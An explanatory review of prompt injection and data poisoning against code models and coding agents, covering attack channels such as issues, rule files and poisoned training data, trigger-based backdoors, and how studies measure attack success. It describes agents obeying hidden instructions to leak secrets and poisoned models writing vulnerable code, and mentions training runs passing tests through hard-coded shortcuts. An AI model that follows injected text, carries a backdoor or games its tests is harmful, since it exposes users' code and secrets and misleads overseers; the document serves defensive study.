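# Prompt injection and data poisoning against code language models: measured success rates, defences and their limits

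## What an attacker can write to, and how it reaches a code model

Data poisoning and prompt injection both attack a language model through the text it takes in. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads while it works. Code models, the language models people use to write, complete or edit program code, are open to both attacks. They learn from code that strangers publish, and many now also read files, browse the web and run commands on a programmer's machine. A code model that does this over many steps is called a coding agent. An attacker doesn't have to break into any system, because an account on a code-hosting site can be enough.

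Attackers have gained more ways to reach coding assistants as the products have developed. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date completion tools to 2020–2022, chat assistants to 2022–2024 and agents to the years since. An attacker could reach a completion tool through little besides its training data. An attacker can also reach an agent through repositories, bug reports, web pages and the descriptions of the tools it uses.

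### Completing code and running commands

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Code completion works the same way, as Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, explain, except that the training text consists of programs. Training sets the model's parameters, written θ, so that the token that really came next in each training text x₁, x₂, … gets as high a probability as possible. In symbols, it minimises

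L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the whole collection. Nothing in this expression depends on who wrote a text or on whether the code in it is safe. If the training programs usually follow a certain line with an insecure setting, the insecure setting becomes the likely suggestion.

An agent puts the same predictor inside a loop. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move from passive completion to agents that find their way around a repository, edit files, run tests and repair their own failures. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for a programmer's own computer:

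1. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, any standing instructions from the user, a note on the working folder and, last, the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the program runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
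4. The program queries the model with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

Anything a command prints goes into the prompt. When the agent opens a file, the file's text, whoever wrote it, joins the context, which is all the text the model can see while handling a request. Each later query repeats the earlier messages and tool results, so the text stays there until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is more than most users will check one by one. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but the sandbox does not cover third-party tools.

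### Two kinds of harm

Studies of these attacks count two different outcomes. In the first, the model writes vulnerable or malicious code. This code does harm only after a person or a program accepts and runs it, and a reviewer may catch it before then. In the second, the agent itself takes a harmful action, such as running a hostile command or sending a file of passwords to a stranger, and the damage can be done before anyone checks.

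Prompt injection and data poisoning can each lead to bad code or to harmful actions by an agent. An injected instruction may be only a request for a badly written function, and a poisoned model may control an agent with shell access. A success rate measured for one outcome does not estimate the rate for the other.

For the first outcome, many researchers classify flaws in code using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software flaw. One of the best known is CWE-89, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes the name a visitor types straight into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. An old and effective remedy is the parameterised query, in which the command contains a placeholder and the database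 treats whatever fills it as a plain value.

### Instructions and data in one stream

That remedy has no counterpart in a language model. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that text includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also traces many attacks on language model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

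In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who is neither the model's user nor its developer hides instructions in material the model will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening model to approve it. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of this kind of attack, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the hostile instruction.

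Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each part of the stream in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. The model should treat text under a tool tag as information and never follow it as instructions. It has to learn this convention from training, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that it does so poorly. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only how a tag changes that activity.

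They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages in which the model reasoned to itself an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. So the model was identifying the source of a passage by how it sounded, and the tags made almost no difference. The token-by-token traces come from one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, but they found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

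David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because next-token prediction inherently lacks a boundary between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues attribute the weakness to how current models represent roles. They argue that a model that accurately represented the source of a text would resist unfamiliar attacks, whereas current defences mostly recognise familiar patterns. Their explanation leaves more room for a fix, though neither they nor David C claim to have one.

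### Where the training data comes from

Injection acts on a finished model. Poisoning acts earlier, and how much of the training data an outsider can influence depends on the stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it taken raw from the internet. Fine-tuning then gives the model a smaller set of good examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), coding agents are usually fine-tuned on curated trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent at work), and their reinforcement signal comes from executing the code.

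*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese model with downloadable weights, gives figures for most of this. The base model was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens in all, including web pages and new snapshots of the major code-hosting platforms. A middle stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, used about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, some 160 billion tokens after filtering. An issue is a bug report or request filed with a software project, and a pull request is a proposed change to its code. To collect that many pairs, the team relaxed its criteria for repositories, but it tightened its quality checks on individual issues. Fine-tuning used trajectories from environments where code could run, and reinforcement learning used more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks.

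Text written by strangers thus enters training well after pretraining. NIST adds that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback sometimes rely on large numbers of people, any of whom could submit something hostile. Keeping only the runs that pass their tests does not solve the problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that some runs pass by using hard-coded answers or other shortcuts. Code can also pass every test of its function and still contain a security hole.

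Makers of closed models disclose less, but the sources they do list look similar. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), source code, pages from its own crawler, synthetic data from its earlier models and, subject to users' settings, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where anyone can publish, technical documentation, open-source software, and chats and coding sessions that users have allowed the company to use.

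Outsiders can learn little beyond these categories. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, assessed many providers' summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they had used, and none named the specific websites it had crawled. Someone who discovers a poisoned page therefore has no direct way to find out which models were trained on it.

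### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Poisoned data can change a model's behaviour generally, for instance by making all the code it writes more likely to be insecure. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting this. Poisoned data can also install a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives variable names, code snippets and words in comments as examples of triggers. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know what to look for will probably see nothing wrong.

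The word "trigger" is used more loosely in practice than its definition suggests. An attacker who poisons a completion model usually cannot control what its users type later. Schuster and colleagues therefore use the word for ordinary situations in which a programmer has to make a security decision, such as choosing an encryption mode. The attacker can wait for such a situation to come up. NIST makes a related distinction between backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, which alters the answers to particular queries.

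Attackers can also alter a model's parameters directly, then offer the modified model for download. This is usually called model poisoning. It requires more access than data poisoning, but it does not depend on a developer collecting a poisoned page.

"Data contamination" is a looser term with two meanings. Chen and colleagues describe poisoning as the contamination of training data, and this section is about that hostile kind. People who test models also use the term when test questions have leaked into a training set and inflated the scores, which is a measurement problem that can occur without an attacker.

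### The channels compared

| Channel | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone with a website, or anyone who buys a domain that a dataset's list of addresses still points to | When a developer next trains on a copy of the page | As long as the trained model stays in use | Potentially every user of the model |
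| Code repositories | The owner, and contributors whose changes the owner accepts | At the next training run, or at once if an agent opens the files | In a model, as long as it stays in use; in the files, until someone cleans them | All users of the model, or only people working with that repository |
| Fine-tuning sets | Publishers of shared datasets, paid annotators, users whose sessions the developer keeps | When the developer fine-tunes the model | As long as that model stays in use | Users of the fine-tuned model |
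| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or altered the model before its release | As soon as the model runs | Sometimes through later fine-tuning and safety training, according to NIST | Everyone who builds on the download |
| Rule files (standing instructions for agents, stored with a project) | Anyone who can change the repository, or whose file a programmer copies | At the start of a session in that project | Until someone removes the text | Everyone who opens the project with an agent that loads the file |
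| Issues | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When an agent reads the issue | For the rest of the session, and again at each new reading | The person running the agent, often a maintainer, and the project itself |
| Retrieved documents | Authors of web pages, manuals and software packages | When a search or tool brings the document into the context | For the rest of the session, and again at each new retrieval | Users whose agents fetch the document |

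Poisoned web text may end up in a model with millions of users, but the attacker has to wait for a training run and hope that the page gets through the filters. A malicious issue reaches one project, possibly within minutes. The attacker can also see whether it worked, at least when the agent replies in public, and try again.

Some material belongs in both halves of the table. A hostile issue may act on an agent today and later end up in the training data of another model, since the GLM-5 team and presumably others train on issues in bulk. I would not assume that text written for one purpose works for the other, but the second chance requires no extra work from the attacker.

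Rule files deserve more suspicion than their appearance suggests. Bolin describes how Codex gathers standing instructions from several sources, labels them as coming from the user, and inserts them ahead of the user's request. By contrast, an issue or a web page arrives as tool output, which the model has at least some training to distrust. Tool descriptions pose a similar risk to rule files. Maloyan and Namiot treat publishers of tools and extensions as a separate class of attacker, more capable than people who can only post content, because agents tend to trust tool descriptions.

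### Origins

Poisoning is older than code models. NIST lists early attacks on spam filters and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues applied poisoning to code completion, showing that a few planted files could lead a model to suggest insecure settings. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and links to a post from that September by the programmer Simon Willison. Ye and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues for the indirect form, in which a web page or other outside text hijacks an agent. Maloyan and Namiot date the arrival of coding agents to 2024.

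## Measuring an attack's success rate

Studies of poisoning and prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reached a defined goal. With k successes in n trials,

attack success rate = k / n

An attack's success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, but researchers define trials and successes differently. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gave a poisoned code model one prompt per trial and recorded a success when a static analyser, a program that looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it, flagged the output. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let a poisoned agent try each prompt 32 times and recorded a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the attacker's command. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents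 in poisoned repositories and recorded a success when a planted secret reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

Tran and colleagues count trials that produce flawed code, while Zhu and colleagues count runs in which secrets have already been stolen, so a 50% success rate would mean a different harm in each study.

Even within one study, the success rate depends on which runs are counted. When Zhu and colleagues asked an agent to run a project's tests, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of all runs and in 51.3% of those in which the agent had read the poisoned file. The lower figure is more useful for estimating overall exposure, and the higher one for studying how the model reacts to hostile text.

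### How judges err

Someone or something has to decide whether each trial succeeded. Five kinds of judge are in common use.

| Judge | What it examines | When it counts too many | When it counts too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Patterns in the code | A suspicious pattern is harmless in its setting | The flaw matches none of its rules |
| Security test | The running program under a simulated attack | Rarely, because the flaw has to show itself | The test never reaches the flaw |
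| Monitored outbound request | Traffic to a server the researchers control | Rarely, if the server looks for a planted secret | The request fails, or the harm needs no request |
| Language model | The code or a transcript of the run | An answer sounds compliant but achieves nothing | The harm takes an unfamiliar form |
| Manual review | The same material, read by people | Reviewers misread an ambiguous case | Reviewers overlook a detail in a long transcript |

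Tran and colleagues used one static analyser, CodeQL, both to select vulnerable training examples and to grade the poisoned model. They argue that using a single tool avoids bias between tools. But any type of vulnerability that CodeQL misses is then missed in both steps, so their success rate is strictly the rate at which the model writes code that CodeQL flags.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, test code by attacking the finished program. They rejected static analysers because those tools match patterns rather than examine behaviour. They accepted a security test only if it failed on a known vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that a failed test guarantees a vulnerability is present, but code can pass and still be vulnerable. The measured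 rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of vulnerable code.

A monitored request is similarly hard to trigger by accident, but it covers only data theft. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test omits destructive commands and lasting compromise of the machine. The test would also count a run as safe if the agent executed the hostile script but the connection failed.

Language models are cheap judges and much less predictable ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers from a test of harmful chat requests. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were real successes, and a recall of 0.974, meaning that it flagged 97.4% of the real successes. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ran from 0.06 to 0.65.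 These two quantities determine how far the reported rate is from the true one:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

On those answers, the trained classifier would overstate the success rate by about 17%. A chat model's estimate would be at most 80% of the true rate, and as little as 6% at the extremes of the ranges. The correction does not apply to a coding test, because precision depends on how common successes are.

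Automated judges can also significantly overestimate attack success, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples. The overestimate was largest for attacks that submit many variants and keep the best one, because this selects for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, an attacker with 32 independent tries per prompt would appear to succeed on 27.5% of prompts even if every try failed.

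Researchers usually check an automated judge by having people label a sample of trials. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether an agent had warned its user, then had two people label 192 transcripts. On 15 of these, at least one person gave no clear label at first. After the two settled their differences, they and GPT-4o each counted 20 warnings. GPT-4o had missed three real warnings and reported three that were not there, so the errors cancelled. Zhu and colleagues call the judge unbiased on this evidence, but 20 warnings is a small number to base that claim on. The errors may not cancel in a subgroup where warnings are rare.

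Hu and colleagues searched the output for the attacker's command, which requires little interpretation. A language model then judged that 93.7% to 98.5% of the commands found, depending on the trigger, would have worked as written. The model checked only the outputs that the search had flagged, so it could not find hostile commands that the search had missed.

### Vulnerable code without an attacker

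Code models write plenty of insecure code on their own, so a study that counts vulnerable code needs a baseline rate, which is how often the model writes such code with no attack.

Wu and colleagues reported the newest overall figures in October 2026. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks that described the required function without mentioning security, then ran hidden tests on the code six agents wrote. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and passed the security tests on 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. About two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

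The tasks are hard by design. For the public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and fixes that changed many lines. Every task also contains a known opportunity for error, unlike most everyday code. Veracode, which sells code-security products, gives milder figures in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). It tested 11 new models on 80 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 topped a later ranking.

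Whether models are improving depends on the comparison. Veracode reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and four years, with no change over that time. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) compared versions within model families and found that the newest version in every family produced more code that was both plausible and secure than the first version did. The average across the models on the market can stay flat while each family improves, for instance if weaker new models keep entering the market.

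Human programmers also write vulnerable code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in Claude's code on 30.2% of 600 tasks and in human programmers' code on 22.7%. The gap was clear in Python but not statistically significant in Java. Earlier models had done badly on these tasks, which may still put a newer model at a disadvantage.

The baseline also shifts with the surrounding code. In November 2026 Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks, with no instructions from an attacker, in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In real C and C++ projects, agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote secure code an average of 35.4 percentage points less often when similar code nearby was insecure. A baseline is therefore useful only if it comes from the same model, prompts, project and judge as the attack.

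### A triggered rate and its controls

Tran and colleagues supply the controls that many studies lack. They fine-tuned a code model to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present, then tested it on real scripts where CWE-20, poor checking of input, could easily arise. The share of vulnerable completions was:

| Model | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90.9% | 5.8% |
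| Original | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The original model did equally well on prompts with and without the trigger, so the trigger itself does not make the task harder. With the trigger present, poisoning added 87.5 percentage points. The trigger accounts for 85.1 of these, the difference between the poisoned model's rates with and without it. The other 2.4 points are a rise that also occurs without the trigger. A tester who never found the trigger would be comparing the poisoned model's 5.8% with the original's 3.4%, and would need roughly 1,200 prompts per model for a good chance of detecting the difference.

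Untriggered rates can even make a poisoned model look safer than the original. In one test set for path traversal (CWE-22), a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, the original model wrote vulnerable code on 29.3% of the untriggered prompts and the poisoned model on 12.8%.

The 90.9% rate also depends on which scripts were chosen. On 1,000 scripts picked at random, many of which presumably gave little opportunity for this flaw, the triggered rate was 46.8%, against 0.3% for the original model. Tran and colleagues had first used CodeQL to confirm that their real-world scripts were secure, which probably helped keep the baseline low, given what Sun and colleagues found about surrounding code.

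Testing a poisoned model on normal tasks shows whether the poisoning did visible damage, which matters because programmers would soon abandon a model that programmed badly. On HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short problems, the poisoned model solved 80.0% and 83.6% at the first attempt, down from 85.4% and 90.5%. These drops of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points are larger than the loss of under 5% reported in the abstract, though a user might still not notice them.

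### Resistance, completed work and false alarms

An agent that does nothing resists every injection. *CodeIPI*, part of the UK government's Inspect Evals collection of model tests, accounts for this by scoring resistance and useful work on the same tasks.

CodeIPI has 45 bug-fixing tasks. In 35 of them, an issue, a code comment, a README file or a configuration file contains a hostile instruction. The other ten are harmless and measure false positives, here meaning refusals to do legitimate work. The scoring software checks for planted secrets in the agent's output, a unique marker in the commands it issues, and changes to sensitive files. A language model judges whether the agent openly flagged the injection. The agent works without a network connection, so an attempted theft fails but still counts against the agent.

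| Model | Resisted the injection | Completed the task | Both (all 45 tasks) | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 75.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 91.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 0% |

None of these models is current. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same resistance rate, although GPT-4o mini completed far fewer tasks. GPT-4.1 has the highest resistance rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest combined score. No model refused a harmless task.

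Every run included a prompt warning the agent about injections, so these figures describe defended agents. Five days after the results, Inspect Evals changed the software to look for planted secrets in tool results, so the earlier version may have missed some leaks.

The last column gives the alert rate, the share of trials in which the agent warns about the hostile content or refuses it. Sonnet 4.6 flagged one injection in 35, and the other models ignored or obeyed theirs without comment. An agent that silently ignores an attack leaves its user unaware that the repository is hostile, and the next agent to open it may obey the injection.

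An agent can warn about an attack without stopping it. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents extra working instructions that included security rules, the alert rate was 14.8%, compared with 10.5% for agents with no added instructions. The attack success rate was nearly the same, at 22.3% with the added instructions and 22.6% without them, partly because warnings often came after the hostile script had run.

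### Repeated tries

Some studies give the attacker several tries per prompt and count the attack as successful if any of them works. Hu and colleagues did this for a backdoor they had planted in a small model's pretraining data. When the trigger was a rare piece of text, 10.5% of prompts produced the hostile command at least once in 32 tries.

If every try had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − p)³². Setting this equal to 0.105 and solving gives

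p = 1 − 0.895^(1/32) ≈ 0.0035

or about 0.35% per try. But prompts differ, and then 0.35% is only the lowest average that fits the data. Suppose the attack always worked on 10.5% of the prompts and never on the rest. The 32-try figure would be the same, and the average per try would be 10.5%. Once a prompt has produced one success, further successes on it add nothing to the 32-try figure, although they do raise the average. In mathematical terms, the curve 1 − (1 − p)³² flattens as p grows, so spreading the same average unevenly over prompts always lowers the 32-try result.

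Hu and colleagues report a single-try success rate of 1.8%, five times the lower bound. If every prompt had been equally likely to succeed, that rate would have produced at least one success within 32 tries on 44% of prompts. The successes were concentrated in fewer prompts than that. Among prompts with at least one success, the command appeared in about 17% of tries.

With a trigger that arises naturally in users' requests, the 32-try rate was 92.7% and the single-try rate was 50.9%. From that 32-try rate, the equal-chance formula would give a single-try rate of less than 8%. The measured rates are averages over three training runs, which varied a good deal. For the rare trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

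Hu and colleagues justify 32 tries by noting that a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that many people will encounter, but the single-try rate is the right one for someone asking what happens when their own agent encounters the trigger once. Controls need the same number of tries as the attacks they are compared with. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of single outputs, and unpoisoned models never produced it. The 0.06% should therefore be compared with the single-try rate of 1.8%, not the 32-try rate of 10.5%.

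### Small samples and zero successes

A measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of trials, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. A method for computing 95% intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. Zhu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which behaves well when rates are near zero. For a measured rate r in n independent trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are

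[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

In CodeIPI, GPT-4.1 followed one of 35 injections, or 2.9% (confidence interval 0.5% to 14.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed four, or 11.4% (4.5% to 26%). These intervals overlap too much to establish that GPT-4.1 is more resistant.

When no trial succeeds, a simpler calculation gives the upper limit. It is the highest true rate that would still produce no successes 2.5% of the time:

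upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7 / n

If a model refuses none of the ten harmless tasks in CodeIPI, the upper limit on its refusal rate is 31%. A model that refuses nearly a third of such tasks could still refuse none of these ten by chance.

Suppose a vendor reports no successes in 720 injection attempts. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.5%. But the 720 attempts may consist of 10 attempts at each of 72 scenarios. Repeating a scenario gives information about how consistently the agent behaves in it, but much less about how it would behave in a new one. If the attack either always or never succeeds in a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 72, and the upper limit on the true rate rises to 5%.

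Real agents fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts carry as much information as

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 that is about 131, and the limit is 2.8%. A test with no successes offers no way to estimate ρ, so a cautious reader should count scenarios. All of these limits also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and keeps adjusting to it, will look for the scenario that the vendor did not try.

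Clustering affects published intervals too. Zhu and colleagues report 45.5% attack success for the task of running tests, with an interval from 41.1% to 50.0%. That interval assumes that some 480 runs are independent, although they come from only 20 repositories. If all the runs in a repository had the same outcome, the interval would run from 26% to 66%. The correct interval is probably much closer to the published one, which is still too narrow for predicting the success rate in other repositories.

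### What a figure of over 85% rests on

Pooling results from different studies hides all these choices. In January 2026 Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and reported in their abstract that attack success rates against leading defences exceed 85% when attackers adapt. They repeated no experiments and took their rates mainly from three sources, so the figure is not an average over all 78 studies.

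Two results in the body of the review come close to its headline claim. One is from MCPSecBench, a benchmark with 17 types of attack on agents that use outside tools. According to Maloyan and Namiot, more than 85% of the attacks compromised at least one platform. Counting an attack as a success if it works on any platform raises the rate in the same way as allowing repeated tries. If 32% of attacks succeeded against each of five platforms independently, 85% of attacks would compromise at least one.

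The other result is a table of six detectors, based on work by Nasr and colleagues. Adaptive attacks got past them 78% to 93% of the time. The average bypass rate is 86%, but the rates for two of the six detectors are below 85%. Getting past a detector is also only one step towards making an agent act. Elsewhere the review reports that the same work broke 12 defences at rates above 90%. It also cites a defence that cut attack success to 2%, but does not state whether the attackers in that test adapted.

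The review also gives inconsistent counts, listing 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction. The 85% figure is a fair warning about relying on a detector against a determined attacker, but it does not estimate the chance that a particular coding agent will obey a malicious issue.

### Checklist for a reported rate

1. Identify one trial. It may be a single output, a prompt with many tries, a whole agent run or a type of attack.
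2. Find the event that counted as a success, and ask whether the harm had already happened or a person still had to accept the code.
3. Look for a human check of the judge on the same kind of material, including trials that the judge marked as failures.
4. Compare the rate with that of an unattacked model on the same prompts, under the same judge.
5. For a backdoor, also compare it with the poisoned model's rate without the trigger, over the same number of tries.
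6. Check how much ordinary work the model completed and how many harmless tasks it refused.
7. See how often the agent warned its user, and whether the warning came before the action.
8. If one success in many tries was enough, look for the single-try rate.
9. Count the distinct scenarios or repositories, and work out the interval again with that number as n.
10. Note the model version, which defences were switched on, and whether the attacker could adapt to them.
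11. Trace a figure quoted in a review back to the study that measured it.

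## Judging the risk from poisoned fine-tuning data

A company that wants its own code model can fine-tune one with downloadable weights, or download one that someone else has already fine-tuned. If the company fine-tunes the model itself, an attacker can publish malicious files and hope the company collects them as training data. If it downloads a finished model, the attacker can do all the fine-tuning and offer the result as a free coding assistant. These attacks require different things of the attacker, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments, but people easily confuse them because both produce a model that writes vulnerable code.

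### Poisoned data and poisoned models

In 2020, Schuster and colleagues tested two attacks, which they called data poisoning and model poisoning, on each of two code completion models. One model was built on GPT-2. The other, Pythia, was an older design that completes only the names of an object's functions and settings. They tried to make the models suggest a weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections, or too few rounds of processing when a program turns a password into a key.

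To test data poisoning, the researchers added at least 800 planted files per setting to a training corpus drawn from 2,800 popular repositories, and counted how often the insecure setting was the model's top suggestion in about 1,500 test files. With GPT-2, the rate rose from 0% to 100% for the weak encryption mode, from 2.2% to 90.5% for the obsolete protocol and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the password setting. With Pythia, the rate for the protocol rose from 0% to 39.5%, but the weak encryption mode was never the top suggestion. The researchers' summary, that several attacks took the rate from under 3% to over 40%, is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish modest effects from complete success and omits Pythia's result for the encryption mode, where the attack failed.

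An attacker who trains the model can target victims much more precisely than one who only plants training data. Schuster and colleagues also tried to confine the bad encryption advice to particular software projects. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 directly, the weak encryption mode became the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target projects' files and 0.3% of other files. With planted training data, the rates were 49.5% and 22.0%. At that rate, many programmers outside the target would see the bad advice, and any of them might report it.

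A data poisoner needs only somewhere to publish, but cannot control what else goes into the training set, which filters the developer applies or how many times the model trains on each file. A model poisoner controls all of this, but has to persuade people to download an unfamiliar model or break into a developer's training system. Schuster and colleagues point out that such a break-in could go unnoticed because it changes only the model's parameter files. Developers typically keep a detailed history of their source code but not of those files.

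Neither attack did much visible damage to general performance. GPT-2 normally had the programmer's real choice among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time. With planted data the figure stayed between 92.6% and 92.9%, and direct fine-tuning lowered it by at most about two percentage points. The harm was easier to see close to the target, where a test of general ability would have missed it. When Schuster and colleagues tested other settings from the same protocol library, data poisoning cut the share of correct top suggestions from 41% to 29%.

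### How few planted files are enough

Later experiments used longer pieces of code instead of single settings. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, including 160 they had planted. They compared the 2020 attack with two new ones, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, whose planted files are harder for data filters to recognise. They gave the model 40 unfinished scripts for each of four types of flaw, and counted a script as a success if any of ten suggestions for it contained the planted flaw.

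*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller experiment. The researchers used three models that translated short English descriptions into Python, and poisoned 20 of roughly 690 training examples. They tested the models on 100 descriptions that could lead to unsafe code. Several of the researchers independently checked every output for the kinds of flaws they had planted.

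| Code model | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Normal performance after poisoning (clean model in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.2% | 20.4% to 41.9%, depending on the attack | Solved 14.6% of HumanEval within 50 tries (17.7%) |
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.2% | 18.5% to 35.4%, depending on the attack | Solved 34.3% to 34.8% of HumanEval within 50 tries (31.7%) |
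| CodeT5+ | 2.9% | 33.3% to 41.2%, depending on the flaw | 47.6% similarity to reference code (48.2%) |
| CodeBERT | 2.9% | 11.8% to 33.3%, depending on the flaw | 46.6% similarity to reference code (46.0%) |
| Seq2Seq, with no pretraining | 2.9% | 6.1% to 9.1%, depending on the flaw | 29.7% similarity to reference code (26.8%) |

The attack success rates on CodeGen would be lower if each script had one suggestion instead of ten. Aghakhani and colleagues also sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the highest rate. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the relevant flaws within ten suggestions on an average of 3.75% of scripts, so TrojanPuzzle, the hardest of the three attacks to filter out, added about 17 percentage points and the older attack added about 38.

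The rates in the bottom three rows come from very few prompts. The highest, 41.2%, is 14 successes in 34 prompts, with a confidence interval from 26% to 58%. The interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, since each rate comes from a single poisoned training set. When Cotroneo and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the training data from 0.7% to 5.8%, the success rate for the two pretrained models climbed steadily, reaching about 81% in the worst case.

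The number of planted examples seems to be a better guide to risk than their share of the fine-tuning data, so adding clean data may offer little protection. Aghakhani and colleagues halved the poisoned share by doubling the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 planted ones. The success rate of the older attack fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%, and that of TrojanPuzzle from 20.4% to 20.0%. For one flaw they reduced the share further, to 0.067%, and saw no significant difference. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a success rate above 80% from 20 poisoned samples in 300,000, though its models described code rather than writing it. The experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues can't separate the effects of number and share, because both rose together.

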